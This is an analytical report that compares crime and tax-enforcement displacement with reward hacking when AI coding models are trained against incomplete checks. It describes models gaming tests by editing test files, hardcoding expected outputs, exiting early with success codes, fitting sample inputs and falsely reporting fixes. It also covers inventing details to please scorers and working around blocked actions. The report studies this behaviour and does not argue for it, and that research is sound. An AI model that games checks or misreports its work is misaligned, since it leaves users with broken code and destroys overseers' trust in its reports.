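# Enforcement displacement in human institutions as an analogy for partially verified AI training

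## What displacement is and how partial checks enter AI training

Displacement happens when enforcement against some violations causes a rise in others that nobody enforces against. The term comes from criminology. For example, police patrol a street, and a burglar who used to work there breaks into houses a few blocks away instead. People who train AI models have begun to ask whether something similar happens in training. Suppose a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to edit the test file so that the tests pass. When the developers penalise the edits, the model stops making them and starts writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

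Both behaviours in that story are known. A written policy for coding models in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) bans them separately, as "test manipulation" and "output hardcoding". A toy test from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark of how readily models exploit tests, requires that f(2) equal 4. A program can pass by hardcoding 4 as the output for input 2, whatever f is supposed to compute.

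The closest documented case is *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team. They trained a small model on 32 coding tasks with locked test files that covered only two or three sample inputs. The model could not edit the tests, and it found formulas that happened to fit the samples. In one task, the samples were 3 and 7, both with the answer 1. The model's program returned 1 for every number of the form 2^k − 1, which is wrong for 15. The rate of such shortcuts fell from 22.3 percent to 2.1 percent once an automatic procedure added tests. Because the files were locked from the start, nobody observed a model switching from editing the tests to fitting the samples. The case shows only that fitting appears where editing is impossible, which is weaker than showing displacement.

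### Kinds of displacement, and how to measure it

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) distinguishes five things an offender can change. For each, the right-hand column below adds an illustrative counterpart for a coding model. Some counterparts fit more loosely than others.

| What changes | Burglar | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Moves to another street | Cheats in code repositories where the penalty does not apply |
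| Time | Works before the patrol begins | Cheats in a later phase of training, after the penalty ends |
| Target | Breaks into shops, no longer homes | Leaves the test file alone and edits the program that runs it |
| Method | Uses the front door after residents gate the back alley | Writes code that recognises the test inputs |
| Type of offence | Turns to street robbery | Leaves the bug in place and reports that it is fixed |

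Guerette uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make so that they can keep offending. When a new burglar takes over from an arrested one, Guerette calls that replacement.

Displaced crime can do more harm than the crime it replaces, or less, as when robbers turn to petty theft. Displaced misbehavior in models can also be more or less harmful. Four detectors that caught file tampering missed the sample-fitting formulas that Lu and colleagues found, so a developer who pushed a model from tampering to such formulas might end up with a problem that is harder to detect.

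The opposite side effect, called diffusion of benefits, occurs when enforcement against some violations also reduces others that nobody enforces against. A project against burglary in shops may reduce shoplifting too. Guerette gives two reasons: offenders are unsure how far the new enforcement reaches, and they come to think the takings no longer justify the effort. For a model, the counterpart would be a penalty on test edits that also made hardcoding rarer. Machine-learning researchers would call this generalisation, the spread of a trained change to situations outside the training.

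The displacement ratio is the rise in unchecked violations divided by the fall in checked ones. In an invented example from Guerette, crimes in a patrolled area fall from 200 to 100, while crimes in a neighbouring area rise from 100 to 150. The ratio is 50/100, or 0.5, meaning that displacement offset half the gain. In another nearby area, crimes fall from 75 to 50, which gives −25/100, or −0.25. This negative ratio indicates a diffusion of benefits. The ratio for the two areas combined is 0.25. At a ratio of 1, displacement is full, and Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, describes prevention in that case as a zero-sum game for society.

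These sums assume that nothing else changed. If crime rose by half across the whole city, the neighbouring area would have reached 150 without any patrol, and the displacement would be nil. Criminologists therefore add a control area that the enforcement cannot have touched. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, built this into a weighted displacement quotient, which Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, writes as

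$$\mathrm{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

where A, B and C are crimes in the target, neighbouring and control areas, before (0) and after (1). If the control area stays at 100 crimes, the figures above give (1.5 − 1)/(1 − 2) = −0.5. The sign is the reverse of the displacement ratio's: a negative quotient means displacement. If the control area rises from 100 to 150, the top line is zero.

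Training offers a better control than any city does, because researchers can run it twice from the same starting model, once with the penalty and once without. Suppose that without the penalty, 300 of every 1,000 solutions edit the tests and 50 hardcode answers, and that with it, 20 edit the tests and 190 hardcode answers. The ratio is (190 − 50)/(300 − 20), again 0.5. Comparing early and late steps of a single run would not isolate the penalty's effect, because cheating can increase without one. In an unpenalised run by Lu and colleagues, cheating stayed rare for about 50 steps and reached about two thirds of all attempts by the end. If a penalty had been introduced at step 50, the rise would have been wrongly attributed to it.

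Any ratio also depends on which shifts the researcher measures. Guerette warns that offenders may switch to crimes that victims seldom report. He and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. The evaluations tested for a shift in place 272 times but for a shift in method, the kind that matters most in the coding example, only 49 times.

### How reinforcement learning works

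Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. For a language model the loop runs like this:

1. The model receives a task and samples several responses. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ.
2. A verifier, meaning the automatic check or scoring model that decides the reward, scores each response.
3. An update adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

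The loop then repeats with new tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the formula behind a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each response gets an "advantage", which is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failing one roughly −0.58. The update then makes the passing responses more likely and the failing ones less likely.

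Suppose that one of the two passing responses solved the problem and the other edited the test file. Both get +1.73. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

The update also applies to the whole response, including parts that did not affect the score. If a passing response ends with a false statement about what the code does, that statement becomes more likely along with the code. If such statements are equally common in passing and failing responses, the increases and decreases in their likelihood roughly cancel, but if they are more common in passing responses, training strengthens them even though no one rewarded them directly. This report therefore distinguishes checked conduct, which can change the reward or penalty through a check, from unchecked conduct, which cannot.

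Verifiers come in two broad types. Some are programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. These checks take few resources to run and seem hard to fool, but they miss some errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs. For 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

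Where no program can judge the result, developers use a learned scoring model. They collect pairs of responses, mark the better one in each pair, and train a second model to give the better one a higher number, which serves as the reward. This check misses any flaws the scoring model fails to detect. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against two scoring models, neither of which verified facts. One gave high scores to confident detail. Models trained on it invented particulars about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of trials, up from 83 and 95 percent at the start. The other rewarded the appearance of diligence, and models trained on it mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look things up.

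Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that fails the task's purpose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists three known tricks for coding tasks: editing tests, special-casing their inputs, and exiting early with a status code that signals success. Reward hacking can occur without enforcement, even in a model that has never been penalised. Calling it displacement adds the claim that a check on one kind of hack caused more of another.

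### Three ways a check can be partial

Institutions can check only some properties of what they oversee. A tax authority can compare the wages on a return with what the employer reported, but it has no similar report for a shopkeeper's cash expenses, so those go mostly unverified. Performance targets also leave some properties unchecked, and Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number for decisions, the more they corrupt it.

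Tests for code are partial in this sense because they check the finished program, not how the model produced it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed the step-by-step records of one of its coding models in training. The model fitted its code to visible tests in 30 percent of attempts, tampered with the tests' expected answers in 3.7 percent, and retrieved an existing solution in 4.3 percent. The team had already closed several known leaks, but attempts with retrieval, which depended on where the model looked, still passed 72 percent of the time, against 60 percent overall. Attempts with test-fitting or tampering passed less often than average. These are correlations, and hard tasks may provoke some of the behaviour, but they suggest that the remaining reward for shortcuts lay in retrieval.

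Unit tests also don't check whether the model's closing report, such as "all issues are fixed", is honest. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the research group Transluce found high rates of false claims of success in transcripts of real coding sessions.

Some checks cover only a random sample of cases. Tax authorities, for example, pick some returns at random and examine them closely. Wang and colleagues did the same in AI training. With a fixed probability, their audit replaced the weaker scoring model's score with one from two stronger models, and subtracted a penalty if the original score had been too high by more than a set tolerance. Checking only some cases lowers the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, and on which the economic theory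 of deterrence rests. But random audits leave no type of conduct permanently safe, so violations have no obvious place to move except into whatever the audit fails to cover.

**Some checks cover only cases beyond a threshold.** Some tax authorities enforce more strictly against firms above a certain size, and firms crowd just below the line, which economists call bunching. In a second design, Wang and colleagues audited a response only when the main scoring model rated it higher than another scoring model did by more than a fixed margin. They set the margin so that 5 percent of the untrained model's responses would qualify for an audit. A response just inside the margin kept its full score.

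Some thresholds give no reason to bunch just below them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which only submissions that passed the tests went on to a model-based judge, which looked for signs of hacking. Submissions that it classed as successful hacks got zero reward. Submissions that failed the tests also earned no reward, so there was nothing to gain by staying below the threshold to avoid the judge. Hacks that the judge did not recognise could still earn reward.

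The difference between these forms matches Gupta and Joshi's distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors occur regardless of what a response contains, so a model cannot learn to trigger them, whereas systematic errors depend on some feature of the response that a model can learn to produce. They describe an experiment in which a faulty verifier accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Unchecked properties and fixed thresholds are systematic gaps, but random audits are not, at least in which cases they catch.

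### Two questions about the analogy

Displacement occurs in AI training if a check on one violation raises the rate of another, compared with the same training without the check. Anecdotes suggest that this happens. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the team's models tried other commands to get around the block. But anecdotes lack a control run, and correcting one violation could just as well reduce others that nobody checks.

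Displacement in AI training, if it occurs, need not have the same causes as displacement among people. Guerette explains the human kind by the offender's motivation, familiarity with other places and methods, and opportunity. A burglar still wants money after a patrol arrives, knows about the patrol, and weighs the next street against giving up. A training update requires none of this. Once editing the tests stops earning reward, other responses that still pass receive positive advantages and become more common. Familiarity does have a counterpart, since, as Gupta and Joshi observe, a model too weak ever to produce a given trick cannot earn reward for it. Foresight is also hard to rule out, because some models write out plans to fool the grader in their reasoning before they act. Rogero quotes several examples.

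A burglar who only hears a rumour of patrols may stay at home. Similarly, if a model's conduct depends on what it expects of a check, what developers tell it about the check will matter too. But if reinforcement alone shapes the model's conduct, the check will matter only through the rewards the model actually receives.

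## Economic models of partly enforced rules

Economists treat rule-breaking as a choice in which a person weighs the gain from a violation against the chance and size of a penalty. The modern theory began with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of the same time and resources. In this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

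### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

Let $Y$ be what an offence brings in, $p$ the probability of conviction, and $S$ the size of the penalty in money. The offender's expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-S) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where $U$ converts money into satisfaction. A higher $p$ or a higher $S$ lowers this sum, so fewer people offend.

Risk-neutral people care only about averages, so the expected penalty, $pS$, determines how strongly they are deterred. A 50 percent chance of paying 100 and a 5 percent chance of paying 1,000 both cost 50 on average, so they deter risk-neutral people equally. The second costs less to enforce, because convicting a tenth as many offenders takes fewer police officers, judges and juries. Becker showed that with risk-neutral offenders, society loses least when it pushes the probability of conviction close to zero and raises the fine to match. The argument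 is stronger for risk-averse offenders, because the rare large fine deters them more than the frequent small one.

Becker also gave reasons to stop short of this. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. And a higher chance of conviction deters people who like risk more than a proportionally larger fine does. Becker thought that real offenders like risk, citing estimates for seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. That inference depends on the theory, though, because offenders who ignore small risks would produce the same pattern without liking risk. Experimenters have since tested the trade-off between frequency and size in AI training.

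Becker mentions displacement only in a footnote. In his model, a person's offences depend on $p$, $S$ and a catch-all variable, and he explains in the footnote that this variable includes the probabilities and punishments for competing offences. He also cites evidence that offenders substitute one offence for another, but he did not work out how large the shift would be.

In 1972, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax. Their taxpayer decides how much income to report without knowing whether an audit will follow. Sandmo (2005), looking back on the model, likened the decision to choosing an investment portfolio: reported income is the safe asset and hidden income the risky one. In a common version, the fine is $\theta$ times the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. Evading one dollar of tax then gains a dollar with probability $1-p$ and loses $\theta$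 dollars with probability $p$. At least a little evasion pays whenever

$$p(1+\theta) < 1$$

If the authority audits 2 percent of returns and the fine equals the evaded tax, a taxpayer can expect to pay an average of 4 cents in back tax and fines for each dollar of tax evaded. The model therefore predicts that almost everyone will hide some income, with risk aversion limiting only how much. Yet many people hide none, partly because the chance of detection is far above 2 percent for income that an employer or bank reports to the authority. Taxpayers' preferences may also differ from those the model assumes. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, considers other descriptions of these preferences to explain why some people never evade.

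In the basic tax model, taxpayers can hide only one kind of income, so displacement cannot arise. Sandmo's reviews also cover versions in which people can work in the black labour market. This gives them a second way to evade tax, and stricter checks on one could affect their use of the other.

### Paying for what an employer can measure

The same problem arises when people earn rewards for good conduct. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants two things from a worker and can measure only one. In one of their examples, a standardised test measures how well a teacher's pupils learn basic skills, but no test measures how well they learn to think for themselves. The teacher chooses how much effort to put into teaching basic skills ($t_1$) and thinking ($t_2$), at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The school pays a fixed salary plus a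 bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of the test result, which equals $t_1$ plus random noise.

What the bonus does to the unmeasured task depends on how the two tasks interact in the teacher's costs. If more drilling leaves less time and energy for discussion, the tasks compete, and economists call them substitutes. If drilling makes discussion easier, they are complements. The symbol $C_{12}$ stands for the amount by which an extra unit of one effort raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. When the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

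$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task, and $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how fast the marginal cost of each task rises. The teacher's risk aversion is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the test. The denominator shrinks the bonus because the teacher dislikes uncertain pay. The numerator accounts for the effort lost on the unmeasured task. For every extra unit of drilling, the teacher drops $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of the other effort, and the school loses $B_2$ on each of them.

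If the test has no noise and $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks do not interact. It falls to 0.5 when $C_{12}$ is 0.5 and rises to 1.5 when $C_{12}$ is −0.5. If the tasks are substitutes, with $C_{12}$ at 0.5, and the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If the unmeasured task is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, which would reward teachers for bad results. Teachers could earn that money without effort by letting results get worse, so Holmstrom and Milgrom treat zero as the practical minimum.

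In their example of a building contractor, a homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. The burden on the contractor depends only on total attention, however it is divided. Any bonus for speed therefore draws all of the contractor's attention to speed, so a fixed fee is best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. This result also assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, since otherwise the homeowner would have no reason to prefer a fixed fee.

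Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than weak incentives. An employer can forbid competing activities, or split the work so that one person gets the measurable tasks and another gets the rest. The employer can then offer the first person a strong bonus, because that person has no unmeasured task to neglect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have reason to maintain their outlets because they own the long-term value, whereas a salaried manager given a commission would let the outlet run down. The pattern fits their theory, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because they designed the theory partly to explain why so many employees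 have weak incentives. Researchers have since applied the model to AI systems trained against incomplete checks.

### A worked example with two violations

The teacher's problem turns into one about enforcement if violations replace efforts and a penalty replaces the bonus. An agent chooses an amount $v_1$ of a checked violation and an amount $v_2$ of an unchecked one to maximise

$$v_1 + v_2 - \frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2}{2} - g\,v_1 v_2 - f\,v_1$$

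Each violation brings in 1 per unit, and the squared terms make further units worth less. The expected penalty per unit of the checked violation is $f$. The parameter $g$, between −1 and 1, describes how the violations interact. They are substitutes if $g$ is positive, meaning that more of one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if it is negative.

At the best choice, a small change in either violation brings no further gain. That gives two conditions:

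$$1 - v_1 - g\,v_2 - f = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - v_2 - g\,v_1 = 0$$

Solving them together gives $v_1 = (1-g-f)/(1-g^2)$ and $v_2 = 1 - g\,v_1$.

| Interaction | Expected penalty | Checked | Unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, g = 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Substitutes, g = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.267 | 0.867 | 1.133 |
| Complements, g = −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Complements, g = −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

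With substitutes, checked violations fall by 0.4 and unchecked ones rise by 0.2, a displacement ratio of 0.5. With complements, checked violations also fall by 0.4, but unchecked ones fall by 0.2, so the ratio is −0.5, a diffusion of benefits.

The ratio equals $g$ in both cases because the penalty does not appear in the second condition and can affect $v_2$ only through $v_1$. Since $v_2 = 1 - g\,v_1$, each unit by which $v_1$ falls raises $v_2$ by $g$ units. This holds at an interior solution, where both amounts are above zero and the agent is free to adjust them. With $g = 0.5$, the checked violation reaches zero at a penalty of 0.5. By then the unchecked violation has risen to 1, and higher penalties change neither.

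Displacement can be full even when $g$ is below 1, if the gain from the unchecked violation wears off more slowly. If $g$ stays at 0.5, $v_2^2/4$ replaces $v_2^2/2$, and the checked violation brings in 1.5 per unit, both violations start at 1. A penalty of 0.3 then lowers the checked violation to 0.4 and raises the unchecked one to 1.6, so the total stays at 2. In general, the unchecked violation rises by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ for each unit the checked one falls, the same fraction as in the teacher's bonus.

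At a ratio of 0.5, the penalty makes things worse if an unchecked violation does more than twice the harm of a checked one. The school in the earlier example should pay no bonus under the same condition.

A coding model could plausibly show both kinds of interaction. It needs only one trick to pass a set of tests, so editing the tests and hardcoding the answers are substitutes. Hardcoding and falsely reporting that the bug is fixed look more like complements, because the false report has a purpose only if the bug is still there. A penalty on hardcoding could then increase test edits and reduce false reports, and a researcher who measured only one of them would misjudge the penalty's overall effect.

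### Announced checks, secret checks and crackdowns

An authority that cannot check everything must also decide how much to tell people about what it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the problem of deterring speeding to analyze school testing. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives the arithmetic for $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. Speeding is worth $V$ per mile to a driver, and the fine is $K$.

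If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine on every mile is $KG/Z$. Drivers speed everywhere if that is less than $V$ and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations, drivers obey on the $G$ patrolled miles, provided that $K$ exceeds $V$, and speed on the others. Announcing is therefore better when

$$\frac{KG}{Z} < V < K$$

Suppose there are 100 miles, 10 officers and a fine of 50. When the officers' locations are secret, the expected fine is 5 per mile. If speeding is worth 8 per mile, drivers speed on all 100 miles when the locations are secret and on 90 when they are public. If speeding is worth only 4 per mile, drivers don't speed at all when the locations are secret, but they speed on 90 miles when the locations are public.

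A tax authority may have to choose between reducing cheating and raising revenue. Suppose a tax return has 100 items, each with 8 in tax due, and the penalty for cheating on an audited item is 50, including the tax. If the authority announces which 10 items it will audit, the taxpayer is honest about those and pays 80. If it picks the 10 at random and keeps them secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything, because the expected penalty of 5 per item is less than the tax, and the authority collects 500. Announcing the audits therefore reduces cheating but brings in 420 less.

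Lazear recommends announcing test questions in advance when pupils find learning hard and might otherwise learn nothing, and keeping them secret when learning is easy. Teachers give young children the exact words before a spelling test, but may tell graduate students only the subject area of an examination.

Lazear assumes that the gain from speeding on one mile does not depend on what the driver does on any other, which corresponds to $g = 0$ and rules out substitution. Announcing where the police are can still raise speeding on unpatrolled roads. In the example where speeding is worth 4, drivers start speeding on 90 miles because the expected fine there drops from 5 to zero. Someone comparing speeding before and after the announcement could mistake this for the displacement in the worked example, where the unchecked violation never carried a penalty. Moving police from one road to another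 can cause the same confusion because it lowers the expected fine on the road they leave, whereas adding police to one road does not change the expected fine on others.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines when police should single out a group that is no more criminal than the rest. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain of being detected. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50 percent chance of being checked, which deters nobody, and there are 50 crimes. Suppose instead that half the population has brown eyes and half has blue, and eye colour is unrelated to crime. If the police check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, only the crime-prone half of the blue-eyed group offends, and there are 25 crimes.

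The example works because people cannot change their eye colour. If the 25 brown-eyed would-be offenders could wear blue contact lenses, the number of offenders would return to 50. Crimes would fall by 25 among people who look brown-eyed and rise by 25 among people who look blue-eyed, a displacement ratio of 1.

A crackdown also helps only when a moderate chance of detection deters few people and a high chance deters many. When the first few checks deter the most, police do better to spread checks evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that, in general, police need to divide people into at most two groups and watch one more closely than the other. They criticise Lazear's simpler scheme for leaving the second group unwatched, because some checks on that group usually reduce crime further.

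They tested the theory on radar records from highways in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police publicised some speed controls in advance. The chance that radar would record a given driver was 20 to 24 percent on announced stretches and about 1 to 2 percent otherwise. After adjustment for traffic, season and day of the week, announcements cut the share of speeding drivers by 2 to 16 percent, depending on the highway and estimation method. When the police budget rose from about 34,000 tickets in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002, officers announced many more controls and kept the intensity of each about the same, as the theory predicts.

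Speeding did not fall on other roads on announcement days, so there was no sign of diffusion. Eeckhout and colleagues argue that displacement was unlikely, because few drivers would leave a highway to avoid radar. The country roads had traffic lights and limits of 50 to 90 kilometres per hour, and slowing down by 20 kilometres per hour over a 40-kilometre stretch added about three minutes. The argument relies on travel times because the radar data covered only highways.

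### What the results depend on

The results of these models depend mainly on three assumptions: enforcement doesn't change the motive for breaking rules, people know what the authority checks, and switching to another violation is easy. Relaxing any of them can remove the displacement from the worked example. In the table, $g$ is 0.5 throughout, and the penalty is 0.3 in every row after the first.

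| Case | Checked | Unchecked | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.667 | 0.667 | – |
| Penalty, with all three assumptions | 0.267 | 0.867 | 0.5 |
| Penalty also lowers the gain from both violations from 1 to 0.7 per unit | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Agent wrongly expects a penalty of 0.15 on the unchecked violation too | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Changing the unchecked amount has a one-off cost above 0.015 | 0.367 | 0.667 | 0 |

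The agent shifts towards the unchecked violation because its motive stays the same. Becker's offender wants money as much after a crackdown as before, so a fine on one source of income makes a competing source more attractive. If punishment also made the agent value violations less in general, both kinds of violation could fall, even if they are substitutes. In the example, the gain from violations would have to drop by 30 percent to cancel the displacement, and by more to produce diffusion.

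An agent decides where it is safe to offend from its **beliefs about detection**. If it mistakenly expects half the real penalty for the unchecked violation, that is enough to hold the violation at its old level, and expecting a larger penalty would reduce it. Guerette's first explanation for diffusion, that offenders are unsure how far enforcement reaches, relies on this kind of mistake and does not require the violations to be complements. Eeckhout and colleagues assume that citizens know their own chance of detection, which is why the police in their model announce crackdowns. Some of the criminologists they cite instead recommend leaving drivers in as much doubt as possible.

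Offenders' beliefs can also change with experience. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) describe offenders with a multi-armed bandit model, in which they learn where enforcement is much as a gambler learns which slot machines pay, by trying them. If this takes time, police can concentrate on the most productive place in the meantime. Displacement would then build up slowly, and a short study would underestimate it. Offending also often stays low for a while after a well-publicised police success. Dilme and Garrett (2015) explain this by the cost to the authority of moving police resources, which gives offenders good reason to expect the police to stay for some time.

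**Easy switching** lets the agent act on the difference between checked and unchecked violations. In the example, raising the unchecked violation from 0.667 to 0.867 gains the agent only 0.015, about 3 percent of the total payoff. Small obstacles, such as having to learn a new method or travel to another district, can therefore prevent displacement. They also weaken deterrence slightly, since an agent who cannot easily switch still commits 0.367 of the checked violation, compared with 0.267 for one who can.

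The last two rows of the table are identical, so a researcher who only counted violations could not tell a mistaken belief from a switching cost. The researcher could distinguish them by truthfully telling the agent that nobody checks the second violation. The mistaken agent would then raise that violation to 0.867, while the agent with the switching cost would not change it.

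## Mathematical models of training against an incomplete check

The economic models describe an agent who weighs a gain against a penalty, whereas a training update moves probability from some responses to others. When training penalizes one violation, other responses become more probable, and the models in this section differ on which ones.

### A formula for the best-trained model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts away from its starting point. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's responses, where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ before and after training. If $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best model maximises

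$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. That requires $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every response, which gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in full. Todorov used it in control theory in 2007, and language-model researchers later largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

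Suppose that a model starts with honest responses at 50 percent, a checked violation at 30 percent and an unchecked one at 20 percent, and that no response contains both violations. A fine then cuts the reward for the checked violation from 1 to 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives these percentages:

| Rewards | Honest | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work earns 1, no fine | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
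| Honest work earns 1, fine | 71.4 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| Honest work earns 0.7, no fine | 4.7 | 57.2 | 38.1 |
| Honest work earns 0.7, fine | 11.1 | 0.0 | 88.9 |

When honest work and the unchecked violation both earn a reward of 1, the violation still rises to about 29 percent, only because probabilities must sum to one. The remaining responses divide the freed 30 percentage points in proportion to their original probabilities. The violation gains 8.6 points, so the displacement ratio is 8.6/30, or 0.29.

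Honest work might earn only 0.7 if the reward is the share of tests passed and honest code fails some of them. The unchecked violation then ends at about 89 percent. Only part of that rise is displacement, because training without the fine would have raised the unchecked violation from 20 to 38 percent. The fine adds 51 points to the unchecked violation and removes 57 points from the checked one, a ratio of 0.89.

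A pass-or-fail reward would produce a smaller shift. If 70 percent of honest responses received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, the unchecked violation would end at 36 percent, because it would not become more common relative to the honest responses that passed.

In the example, the displacement ratio always equals the unchecked violation's share of everything except the checked violation, so it lies between 0 and 1 and diffusion of benefits is impossible. When honest work earns less, weakening the drift penalty makes displacement worse, raising the ratio from 0.35 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.99 at $\beta = 0.05$. Some developers periodically reset the starting point to the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the formula, $k$ rounds of training with such resets are equivalent to dividing $\beta$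 by $k$.

### What the example omits

Real responses can contain several violations at once. Suppose that 30 percent of responses hardcode answers, 20 percent falsely report success, and 15 percent do both. If a fine eliminates hardcoding and all other responses earn the same, false reports fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent, because most of them came with hardcoding. The ratio is −0.43. In general, a small change in the reward moves each feature of the responses in proportion to the covariance between that feature and the change. For a small fine on the checked violation $c$, the displacement ratio for an unchecked violation $u$ is therefore

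$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

It is positive if the two violations tend to occur in different responses and negative if they tend to occur together.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance rule on a small language model. They altered a learned scoring model to raise or lower the reward for features such as headings and lists, and made their forecasts before training began. The covariances explained 82 percent of the change in the main features after 200 steps. A forecast based only on the altered rewards for those features explained 50 percent, mainly because it missed changes in length. The shifts levelled off at about half the size that the formula implies, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its final size. The features were stylistic, and nobody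 has shown that violations follow the rule equally well.

The same rule applies to traits that the reward ignores. In a small simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait outside the reward function spread when it tended to accompany good actions and shrank when it tended to accompany bad ones.

The example also assumes that equally rewarded responses keep their relative odds, which is often false when training proceeds in small steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in which plain gradient ascent widens the lead of the more common of two equally rewarded responses. Suppose that each of the three responses has its own parameter, there is no drift penalty, and honest work and the unchecked violation both earn 1. By the time the checked violation has fallen to 1 percent, the unchecked one has dropped from 20 to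 about 9 percent, a ratio of about −0.4. If the unchecked violation instead starts at 50 percent and honest work at 20, the unchecked violation rises to about 90 percent and the ratio is about 1.4. The same fine can therefore produce diffusion or more than full displacement, depending on whether honest work or the unchecked violation was more common at the start.

In a neural network, responses also share parameters. Lowering the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others that the network computes in similar ways, even on tasks where the penalty never applied. This is one way a penalty on editing tests could also reduce hardcoding. Li and colleagues found that sharing parameters can make the same wrong answer less or more likely, depending largely on how many tasks accept it.

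### The nearest unblocked strategy

An older argument in AI safety concerns systems that search for the best way to achieve a goal. If designers forbid one strategy, such a system will probably find a similar one that the ban does not cover, since whatever made the forbidden strategy effective often makes similar ones effective too. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem and expect it where there are too many options for designers to list every variant. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer can check every square, so a ban on the centre leaves no near-copy of that move for the system to find.

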